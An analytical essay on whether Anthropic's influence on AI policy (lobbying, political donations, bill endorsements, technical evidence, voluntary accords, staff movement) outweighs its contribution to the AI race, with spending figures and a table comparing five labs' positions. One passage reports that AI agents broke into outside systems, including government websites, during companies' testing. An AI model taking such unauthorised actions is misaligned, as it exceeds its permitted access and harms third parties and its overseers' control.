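# Weighing a frontier AI lab's influence on policy against its effect on the AI race

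## Why a lab's policy influence is set against its effect on the race

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. All of them try to influence governments, as large companies do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stands out because it cites policy influence as part of its reason for building such systems at all.

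Anthropic warns in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). The company builds the technology anyway, and holds that success in building it earns a say in how everyone else builds it. Whether that is a good reason to build it depends on how much the lab's influence improves the rules and how much its participation worsens the race.

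### The seat-at-the-table argument

The journalist Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes the theory as the belief that leading on AI brings "a seat at the table in Washington", which a company can use to push for policy adequate to the risks. This seat-at-the-table argument has four premises.

1. Powerful AI is coming regardless. If this lab stayed out, others would build much the same systems at much the same time. The test is an estimate of acceleration: how many months sooner a given level of capability arrives because the lab exists or competes.
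2. Governments listen to leaders. Officials give a company at the frontier more weight than they would give the same people at a university or a charity. Testing this means finding the channels that run from lab to rule, then judging how much of any rule is the lab's doing.
3. This lab will ask for better rules than its rivals would. The record of what each lab asked for and opposed bears on this, together with a check for regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.
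4. The gain exceeds the harm of one more competitor. This needs a value for the rules, a cost for the acceleration, and a common unit for the two.

Even if powerful AI is certain to arrive, as the word "regardless" in the first premise implies, it might arrive half a year sooner because one more strong company is trying to build it. The first two premises are also in slight tension, since a lab far enough ahead to get special attention from governments is probably also far enough ahead to make its rivals hurry.

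Anthropic's own writings contain parts of this argument, and the part about policy has grown over time. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) mainly argues for research. It says that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how both change with scale. It also argues that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who work with them could produce convincing evidence of it. If safety proved unsolvable, Anthropic's role would be to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act. Influencing policy through such evidence requires access to frontier models, though not obviously a lead in the market. Anthropic also conceded that safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called the choice a "balancing act".

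Money has a larger role in the account Askell and Carlsmith give in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training to shape its models' values. They call the company's position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. They write that commercial success gives Anthropic more impact on the field, "including policy issues and industry norms". They state the first premise, that powerful AI is coming regardless, only as a condition and offer no evidence for it. They also think a wiser and better coordinated civilization would approach AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, so the bet is a response to a world that already falls somewhat short of that.

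By November 2026 the claim had become broader. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counted advocacy for "appropriate societal guardrails" among the ways the company could bring the total risk from AI below what it would be if Anthropic did not exist (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). That claim depends on a counterfactual, what would have happened without the lab or without its action. Nobody can observe this, so the argument has to rest on estimates rather than on a list of things the lab has done.

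Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a fuller version of this argument before Anthropic was a market leader. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023) listed a "successful, careful AI lab" as one of four ways to lower the odds of catastrophe. Such a lab would need to be only moderately competitive, provided it worried much more about safety than its peers did. It could earn money for safety work, set practices that other companies copy, and give safety-minded people the standing to be influential later, in government and elsewhere. Karnofsky also had the impression that governments, once they decide to regulate, prefer to hire from and copy whatever already works. On this account, a lab influences policy mainly through its example and its people, and less through lobbying. Karnofsky still supported this route in an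 interview recorded in July 2025, after he had joined Anthropic. The summary in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* describes it as "prototyping policies regulators could mandate".

Karnofsky disclosed in the 2023 essay that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He also wrote that the lab's effect on speed can stay small if it releases nothing more advanced than other labs have already released. Anthropic now states on its policy page that it "builds the world's most capable AI systems". If that is true, the company seems unlikely to meet Karnofsky's condition for long.

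### The opposing thesis

Opponents argue that a lab's need for money and staff limits the rules it will support. Training the next model requires both, and investors and scarce staff are more readily drawn to a company that looks likely to win. Such a company can support rules on disclosure and testing, which burden it little, but it will resist any rule that slows the work it has promised investors. When the lab with the strongest reputation for caution then tells governments that stricter rules are unnecessary, it may do more damage than a lab without that reputation would. The lab also speeds up the whole race, because each strong release forces rivals to respond and shows investors that there is room for another contender.

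Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, a set of reading notes on the 2023 essay, found no discussion there of the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom would face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". Matuschak also found no explanation of why other labs would heed Anthropic's safety work, or of how the company would deal with governments. The incentives have grown since. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, and concludes that the head of the company now winning the race is the wrong person to set its pace. Hashim is troubled by a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026,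 which was weaker than the main bill already there and reads to him like business interests winning out.

Taken literally, "any rule that slows it" is too strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and asked for government support where the law makes it hard for them to coordinate. In another passage that Lansing quotes, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that it has advocated, and will probably continue to advocate, rules that could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Neither statement proves much alone, because lawyers list every conceivable hazard as a risk factor and Amodei expects the companies to keep their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown.

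This evidence is still consistent with a narrower thesis, that a lab that depends on investors will accept rules that slow everyone and fight those that would make it lose its place. This is less damning than the original thesis, because most people worried about a race want a rule that binds all the labs, and a leader's support for one could help a good deal. That support also attracts the opposite suspicion, that strict rules would lock in the leader's dominance. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this charge when Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June.

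### Who makes the rules

As Anthropic notes, only governments can set industry-wide rules with the force of law. In the United States, both Congress and the states can do so. One bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on July 23, 2026. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

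States acted on frontier AI before the federal government did, through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, and Anthropic advocated for all three. A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have allowed this for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Preemption complicates any credit a lab might claim for federal policy, because a federal rule it helps to pass may override a state rule that was already working.

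The European Union regulates AI in its member states through the AI Act, and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers can meet the Act's duties. Standards bodies work at a more technical level. ISO, the international standards organization, publishes ISO 42001, an AI management standard that companies can be certified against. Technical standards generally aren't binding until a law or contract refers to them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK AI Security Institute both test models before release.

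Companies also make voluntary agreements. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but leaves the companies to police themselves. Basu describes the executives crowded around one table with the president. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The scene supports the second premise, since the seats went to frontier labs and their main supplier. It supports the third less, because companies with no special reputation for caution were also there and all of them signed the same undemanding text.

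### What racing means

A company races when it moves faster, or with less care, than it would choose to without competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would be better off if everyone held back, yet each does better by continuing to race, whatever the others do. Leo Gao, on OpenAI's technical staff, concluded that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". In a true prisoner's dilemma one company's restraint achieves little, which is why both sides of the argument care so much about rules that bind everybody.

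A lab's competitive effects are all the ways its presence affects its rivals, including speeding them up and any pressure on them to take less care. In principle, a lab could instead lead its rivals to take more care. Amodei claims that this happens, and calls it a "race to the top". When recruits accept an offer because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing about it from a few candidates. The evidence is one executive's recollection of hiring, which outsiders can hardly check. Even if he is right, the benefit reaches other labs without passing through any government, so it should be counted separately from policy influence, because counting it under both would overstate the lab's benefits.

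### Three decisions that need different comparisons

Someone who asks whether Anthropic's influence justifies its part in the race may be asking about any of three decisions, each with a different counterfactual.

The largest question is whether the lab should exist. The comparison is with a world in which the company never formed, its founders perhaps stayed at OpenAI or did research elsewhere, and its investors put some of their money into rivals. In that comparison, all of the lab's influence counts in its favor and all of its acceleration counts against it. Closing the lab today would not undo the speed-up of past years, and competitors would pick up its customers and staff. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky told the host, Wiblin, that rivals would greet Anthropic's withdrawal with "This is awesome!" and would find recruiting easier. That seems plausible and is a reason against closing,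 but it does not show that founding the company was harmless.

A lab that already exists can push the frontier further or follow close behind. In deciding whether to lead, it should weigh only the extra influence it would gain by leading against the extra acceleration it would cause. Amodei acknowledges both effects, saying that a leader can pull other companies upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. If a lab would keep most of its influence in second place, even a good argument for its existence gives it little reason to lead. Anthropic once acted on something close to this view. It recounted in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, prioritized using it for safety research, and begun to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and the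 best public models had narrowed.

A verdict on the lab does not settle the smaller question of whether one person should join it. That depends on who would otherwise take the job and on the best other use of the applicant's time. Karnofsky called helping AI labs the "highest-downside" option on his list. He wrote that anyone who helps a lab stay in the race has to judge how far to trust its leaders, and he saw no failsafe way to do it, because leaders can nearly always argue that they must move fast now to do good later. He also argued that joining is not simply being part of the problem, since most people who push AI forward do not share the worry about catastrophe and would carry on even if everyone who does share it stayed away.

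The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio takes the other side. Transformer, which also published Hashim's article, ran his advice in October 2026 under the headline "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Someone could follow that advice and still believe that Anthropic's existence has improved the law, or could wish the company had never started and still join its policy team, hoping to change what it asks for.

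## Finding the channels through which a lab shapes rules

To credit a lab with part of a rule, an investigator has to trace a path from something the lab did to the words that a legislature or agency adopted. The eight main channels are registered lobbying, election money, drafting bill text, public endorsement, technical evidence, voluntary commitments, work with standards bodies and testing institutes, and staff who move between labs and government. Lobbying and election money have the best public records, because US law requires companies and campaigns to report much of what they spend. Those dollar figures measure effort rather than influence, and a lab may well influence a rule more with one letter of support than with a year of lobbying.

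### Registered lobbying

A lab's lobbyists meet the congressional aides who write bills and the officials who write regulations. They explain what the company could accept and often leave suggested wording. If an aide uses that wording and the bill gets through committee, both chambers and the president, the wording becomes law. Few bills get that far. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), counts at least 99 AI bills before the current Congress. Much lobbying therefore aims to stop or stall a bill, and when it succeeds, there is no new law to examine.

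Companies that lobby the federal government file reports every quarter. The reports list who lobbied, for whom, on what, and what it cost, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a site that republishes them. The figures below come from two 2026 Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again*, and from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

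| Federal lobbying | Q1 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.36m | $1.0m | $1.6m | $1.97m |
| OpenAI | $0.56m | $0.92m | $1.0m | $1.2m |

Anthropic's spending grew more than fivefold in five quarters. Spending by the chipmaker Nvidia fell from $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.25 million in the second quarter of 2026.

POGO puts the three companies' combined lobbying spending at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from the previous quarter and 61% from a year earlier. Spending did grow, but POGO's total is probably too high. Its growth rates imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, whereas the company figures that Stan gives add up to $4.42 million. For the third quarter of 2025, they imply about $4.7 million, whereas the companies' own figures come to about $3.8 million. Double counting may explain the gaps.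 A company's own figure should already include its payments to outside lobbying firms, as LegiList points out, so adding the firms' reports counts those fees twice. If the total for the third quarter of 2026 is too high by the same proportion as the second-quarter one, the three companies spent around $5.4 million, and growth over the year was closer to 40% than 61%.

On either count, the labs spend much less than the largest technology companies. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other Big Tech firm. That is about three times what Anthropic spent in the second quarter. The labs also compete for attention with everyone else lobbying on AI. More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four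 Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for AI work that year. If influence depended only on spending, Anthropic would have rather little. The seat-at-the-table argument works only if a lab has some other advantage, such as expertise or a reputation for candor, that makes its few million dollars more effective than Meta's.

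The filings are also vague about what the money was for. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects, and its lobbyists met members of the House and Senate and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A filer has to name the subject, but not the side it took or the wording it wanted. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their time on lobbying also doesn't have to register, so a chief executive who meets a few senators each year usually won't be named in any filing.

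Federal figures also leave out state lobbying (Fortune, 2026). States keep their own registers under their own rules, and anyone studying the California, New York or Illinois laws on frontier AI has to start with those. Companies also lobby through trade associations. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives a combined total of $20 million for the associations and 11 technology companies in the first quarter of 2026. When an association opposes a bill, an outsider generally cannot tell which members pushed for that and which went along.

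### Election money

Election money affects policy earlier, by helping to decide who will write the laws. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, but it must disclose its donors to the Federal Election Commission. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit may also spend on politics, and generally does not have to name its donors publicly.

On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which it described as a bipartisan 501(c)(4). The company said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards and that few organized efforts existed on the other side. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, a New York Post story (Earle, 2026), reports a second $20 million gift in late July and calls the recipient a super PAC. If the recipient is instead a 501(c)(4), which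 generally doesn't have to disclose its donors, the public knew about the first gift mainly because Anthropic chose to announce it.

The main group on the other side is Leading the Future, a super PAC with billionaire backers. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect allies who favor lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two political groups of its own, according to Issue One (2025). By April 2026, the major AI players had put almost $200 million into super PAC operations, according to an estimate quoted in Fortune. Anthropic had given about a tenth of that sum by then.

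Most of the money seems to be on the side opposing regulation, though Anthropic's $40 million is an exception. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

Executives also give as individuals. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Amodei gave his own money to a super PAC that favors AI safeguards. Earle describes Leading the Future, which is on the other side, as linked to OpenAI. Leicht's essay on Anthropic's political strategy, *Anthropic Against Itself*, cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as a precedent for lab leaders who fund super PACs while their company keeps some plausible deniability. An investigator who searches the records only for a lab's name will miss these gifts.

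The best-known contest between the two camps was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, one of the state laws on frontier AI. Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC backing him, as part of a $10 million effort by groups with ties to Anthropic, according to Earle. Leading the Future attacked him, and he lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. One primary is weak evidence about AI policy, because voters had plenty of other reasons to choose between two Democrats. But the money may have had an effect beyond Manhattan. A legislator in another state who sees a colleague sponsor an AI law and then face heavy attack advertising might quietly drop a similar bill. Leading the Future would then have shaped policy in a state where it spent nothing, and campaign filings would not show it.

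The effect of Anthropic's gifts is even harder to see. By September Public First Action had spent little of its money on races, apart from the Bores contest and about $100,000 on an advertisement praising Representative Nikki Budzinski of Illinois. The Congress elected in November 2026 does not sit until January 2027, so it has not yet cast any votes that could show what effect either side's election spending had.

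### Writing the text and vouching for it

A lab can also draft all or part of a law. Congressional offices have small staffs and few people who have trained a large model. An office that wants a bill to cover only the most powerful systems needs a definition of those systems, and a lab can supply one quickly. The definition may matter a great deal, since moving a threshold for computing power or revenue can bring a dozen more companies under the law or exempt all but three.

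Legislatures publish each version of a bill and each amendment with the names of the members who introduced them, but not the names of the people who wrote the text. Anthropic's draft federal bill is unusual because outsiders got to read it. Without a leak, the usual method is to compare a bill with a company's published proposals and look for shared phrases. This can find copying, but it will miss clauses that a lab persuaded an aide to delete.

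An endorsement leaves a much clearer record because it is meant to be public. Industry groups often tell legislators that a safety bill would be impossible to comply with or would drive companies out of the state, and legislators can't easily check these claims. If a company that the bill would bind says it can comply, the objection loses much of its force. Leicht describes the reasoning among legislators as "if Anthropic is on board, it can't be that toxic". Anthropic's support can reassure them because the company's position is somewhere between those of the safety organizations and the rest of the industry.

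Leicht thinks this usefulness is running out. He argues that Anthropic's support counts as an industry endorsement only while legislators see the company as a fairly normal part of the industry. If its public strategy gets too far ahead of its peers', or if it looks like an ally of one party, its opponents can treat it as another advocacy group. He also expects AI laws to pass increasingly as one camp's victory over the other, so approval from a company between the camps will matter less.

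The first part of this argument is plausible because support from a company that likes nearly every safety bill carries almost no information. Suppose a legislator thinks a bill is equally likely to be workable or unworkable. If a lab would endorse 90% of workable bills and 30% of unworkable ones, its endorsement should raise the legislator's estimate that the bill is workable to 75%, which is 0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9 and 0.3. If the lab would instead endorse 80% of unworkable bills, the estimate should rise only to about 53%.

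Anthropic does not appear to endorse bills indiscriminately. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Anthropic was the only major company that did not reject it outright, but it sought a compromise instead of simply backing the bill. Legislators could therefore learn something from its support for the milder SB 53 a year later. An endorsement also signals both that a frontier company can comply with a rule and that the industry will tolerate it. If Anthropic accepts rules that other companies would not, that weakens the second signal far more than the first, because Anthropic would have to obey the law itself and knows roughly what compliance would cost.

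The bills' outcomes offer only limited evidence of Anthropic's influence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, but SB 53 asked for much less, and Leicht suspects it would have become law with or without Anthropic's support. Anthropic also backed the New York and Illinois laws, and its reputation as an outlier evidently did not prevent them from passing.

Leicht's political forecasts can be tested somewhat better. Before Anthropic first gave money to Public First Action, he wrote that such a gift would not surprise him and warned that opponents would then portray the company as funding people who want to slow AI down. Anthropic made the gift, and by September, according to Earle, some members of Congress were describing its safety campaign as a disguised attempt to shut out competitors. That supports Leicht's account of how endorsements lose their value. He also thought that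 distance from the Trump administration would reduce the company's influence, and noted that it had not been invited to a high-level White House event on AI. The evidence for this forecast is more mixed. Axios reported that early in 2026 Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models while officials accused it of being "woke". But in September its executives were at the White House to sign an agreement with the president.

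Leicht seems right about Republicans in Congress and less right about state legislatures, though a handful of cases is too few to be sure. His argument complicates the seat-at-the-table argument, which credits a lab for wanting stricter rules than its rivals do. The further a lab's position is from its rivals', the less a legislator can infer from its approval about the rest of the industry. A statement of support from Meta might change more votes than one from Anthropic because it would be unexpected.

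An endorsement appears in the public record as a dated letter or statement, but the negotiation before it usually stays private. A lab might obtain three amendments that weaken a proposal and then publicly support what is left, and a reader who sees only the final letter would count this as help.

### Technical evidence

Labs know things about their models that nobody else does, and they can share this knowledge through testimony to legislators, comments to agencies or published incident reports. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites anyone to comment in writing, and has to consider the comments before it issues the final rule. Most agencies post the comments online, so this is one of the few channels where outsiders can read nearly everything that companies formally submitted.

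Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used those postings to find out who supplies evidence to regulators. They collected 40 federal dockets on AI from 10 agencies, including proposed rules and requests for information. These had drawn 13,698 comments. Removing duplicates, supplementary files and comments shorter than two pages left 2,664. Most of the short comments came from individuals. The researchers then used language models to extract each citation and to help sort the sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites. They checked the extraction against about 100 comments they had labeled by hand.

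Tran and colleagues found that, at equal length, comments to regulators from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the formal argument to the associations that represent them.

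The researchers also found that more than half of commenters cited their own organization's work at least once, and businesses did not stand out. Just 38 organizations of several types produced about 55% of these citations. In a follow-up analysis of research articles, 64% of businesses' citations to their own research went to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, against 38.5% for universities. The paper's discussion says at one point that businesses cite their own research most often, but its figures show that universities cite theirs far more.

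These results weaken the idea that companies control regulators through the volume of evidence in their comments. They show less about frontier labs, because the business category's 709 comments come from companies of all kinds and the study did not single out the labs. A lab's most valuable evidence, such as a safety report on a new model, also tends to appear on its own website. The study would class that report with blog posts and news stories, though one page describing what a model did in testing might matter more to a regulator than fifty citations to published papers.

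Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether any of this evidence changed a rule, partly because many of the dockets have not led to one. The earlier research they review is mixed. Several studies found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But a 2026 study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to show a court that they considered it, so an agency quoting a lab's submission is weak evidence of the lab's influence.

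Incident reports can influence policy faster than formal comments on proposed rules. In September 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during testing (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In the same month, an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly with a warning about existential risk, and Amodei published his call for a slowdown. The three events dominated that month's debate on technology policy, and none would appear in a lobbying filing.

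Leicht considers this the most valuable thing a frontier lab can offer. When an AI system causes a small harm or nearly causes a large one, somebody has to establish what happened, and often only the developer has the data. He worries that advocacy makes this evidence less credible, because a skeptical official who knows that Anthropic wants a certain law will discount any alarming finding it releases, whether or not the company exaggerated. He would therefore have the company do less advocacy to protect its credibility. If he is right, a lab cannot simply add up the benefits of lobbying, donations and evidence, because more lobbying or donations may make its evidence less effective. The public also sees only the incidents that companies disclose, and cannot know how many they withhold.

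### Voluntary commitments

A company can promise to do something before any law requires it. Legislators may later copy the practice because companies have shown it can work, as happened with the frontier safety policies that labs published for themselves. A government agency can also write such a promise into a contract when it buys a model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the five leading American labs and Nvidia signed in September 2026, is a promise rather than a rule. Congress did not vote on it, and Trump called it "morally binding", which amounts to saying that it has no legal force. A signatory that ignored the accord's call for outside evaluators and board oversight would risk embarrassment but face no penalty under it.

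Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month, as Lau and colleagues report, so the labs' public alarm may well have helped to change his position. Yet Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that same month. The accord could be a first step that makes a later law easier to pass, but it could equally have given politicians something to point to while the bills stalled. The public text and list of signatories do not help to choose between these readings. That would require seeing the drafts, which could show whether any company asked for stronger terms and which ones refused.

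Florida, meanwhile, sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If the state succeeds, something similar to what six companies promised will become binding, but only for OpenAI.

### Standards and testing institutes

Once a law refers to a technical standard, the people who wrote the standard have in effect written part of the law. Standards committees need volunteers with technical knowledge and spare time, and large companies can supply both. Anyone can obtain the final standard, sometimes for a fee, but the drafts and the arguments over them mostly stay within the committee. A lab's engineer on such a committee could narrow the definition of a serious incident with few outsiders noticing.

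Tran and colleagues cite a related argument by Yew and Judge that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that suit AI companies. This is a fair worry about any standard that companies help to write, but it doesn't mean they should stay out. A testing standard written without anyone experienced with frontier models would probably be bad.

Government testing institutes depend on the labs even more directly, because they can test a model before its release only if the developer gives them access. A lab that gives early and generous access helps the institute learn what to look for, and the institute's methods may later become the tests that a law requires. The institutes publish some of their results, but the terms of access often stay private, as do many of the detailed findings. This channel also overlaps with ordinary lobbying. In the second quarter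 of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Staff who move between labs and government

People who move between labs and government take their ideas and knowledge with them. A former official who joins a lab knows which aide will draft a bill and which objections will worry the agency. Someone who leaves a lab for government may write the rule, or may simply be the one who knows whether a proposed test is possible. Karnofsky's hope that a careful lab would give safety-minded people the standing to be influential later depends largely on this channel.

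Lobbying reports name each lobbyist and any recent senior government posts they held, and LegiList compiles this information in a directory. The reports are incomplete, however, because many policy employees never register as lobbyists, and a former official who only advises colleagues on strategy need not appear. Public biographies and news reports fill some of the gap. Leicht notes that people in Washington noticed Anthropic's high-profile hires of former Biden officials, and that other labs have made such hires too but get less scrutiny for them. The same hire can help with one administration and hurt with the next, so the number of former officials a lab employs is a poor guide to its influence.

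It is also hard to tell how much influence to credit to the lab. If a former Anthropic researcher joins an agency and writes a good testing rule, the lab might deserve some credit for training that person. But the researcher might have gone into government even if the lab had never existed, perhaps from a university and some years earlier.

For someone tracing a particular rule, the places to look and the main gaps are these.

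| Channel | Public record | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbying | Quarterly federal filings with costs, subjects and lobbyists' names; separate state registers | The side a company took, the wording it wanted, and its role inside trade associations |
| Election money | Super PAC reports to the Federal Election Commission; companies' own announcements | Donors to 501(c)(4) groups; legislators who drop a bill for fear of attack advertising |
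| Drafting bill text | Successive versions of a bill, amendments, occasional leaks | Who wrote or removed a clause |
| Public endorsement | Dated letters and statements | Changes a lab obtained in private first; whether any vote depended on its support |
| Technical evidence | Hearing transcripts, comment dockets, published incident reports | Private briefings, undisclosed incidents, and the effect on officials |
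| Voluntary commitments | The text and its signatories | Terms that companies refused; whether they keep the promise |
| Standards and testing | Final standards and some test results | Committee drafts, terms of access, unpublished findings |
| Movement of staff | Past government posts in lobbying reports; biographies | Advisers who never register; what people would have done without the lab |

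## Recording what each lab asked for and opposed

Labs use each of these channels to make specific requests, such as to pass a bill, drop a clause or raise a threshold. A dated record of these requests is the best available test of whether a lab such as Anthropic asks for better rules than its rivals do. People who agree on the facts of Anthropic's lobbying still reach opposite conclusions about it, often because they compare its requests with different things.

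### Choosing the comparison

It is better to compare a lab's request with the strongest proposal under serious debate at the time than with having no law at all. Nearly any bill looks good compared with no law, including one that a company offers to head off something stricter. The danger is displacement, in which a weak rule takes the place of a stronger one that might otherwise have passed. A lab that asked for the weak rule would then look helpful even though it had left the public worse off.

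A proposal should count as "serious" if it had a realistic chance of becoming law, for example because it had sponsors from both parties and was before the right committee. An essay demanding a ban on all large models would not qualify, and a lab that ignores one has not stopped a law from passing.

This test has a weakness, because the large labs may help decide which proposals count as serious. In a December 2026 post on X, Amodei told a critic that California's SB 1047 never had a chance in its original form, and that a bill like it will almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company is neutral or supportive. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026), reproduces the post in translation. If Amodei is right, a lab could oppose a strict bill, watch it fail, and then truthfully describe a milder one as the strongest available. The record is therefore more useful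 if it includes the proposals under consideration before the labs took their positions, as well as after.

The record should include private positions too. Amodei writes that most of Anthropic's policy work happened in private, with many such efforts behind each newspaper article he published. Outsiders learn about this work from leaked documents, executives' later recollections and critics with unnamed sources, which are not equally reliable. A useful entry gives the date, the wording the lab wanted, who heard the request, and how it became known.

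### Five labs and five sets of rules

The 2025 entries come mainly from the companies' public statements and from reporting on their lobbying up to September of that year. A dash means the company's own position is not established, which is different from being neutral.

| Rules | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its 2025 code of practice | Not among the companies caught lobbying against the Act's rules for general-purpose models; signed the code | Lobbied against those rules; signed the code | Lobbied against those rules; signed the code | Lobbied against those rules; refused to sign the code | Signed only the code's safety and security chapter |
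| SB 53, California (2025) | Endorsed it; by June 2026 held that transparency laws were no longer enough | Opposed it by letter | — | Called it a step in the right direction after the legislature had passed it | — |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Its policy lead criticized it in June 2025; the company later supported it | — | Trade groups that represent it opposed the bill | Trade groups that represent it opposed the bill | — |
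| Moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed it publicly in June 2025 | Supported a moratorium | Supported a moratorium; wanted a light federal framework alongside preemption | Supported a moratorium | — |
| Federal bills (2026) | Published a framework in June; circulated a draft bill that leaked in October; proposed five principles in November | Published a framework in June, with preemption its most detailed part | — | — | — |

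Anthropic is the lab most favorable to regulation in most of these rows. This supports the claim that it asks for better rules than its rivals do, but doesn't show how its requests compare with the best rules on offer. In the EU row, OpenAI, Google and Meta seem to have avoided opposing the Act in public while they lobbied against part of it, so their press statements alone would not show their objections.

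The table has few entries for xAI, whose record on regulation is mixed. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, endorsed SB 1047 in 2024, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

Some of the support in Anthropic's column also required little sacrifice. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic noted that the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, added that the company had proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue. His December post describes Anthropic's role more favorably. He says that Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to SB 53, and that the bill's author then had to make concessions so that a second large company, which he does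 not name, could be at least neutral. Publishing the earlier draft would let outsiders check how much stronger it was.

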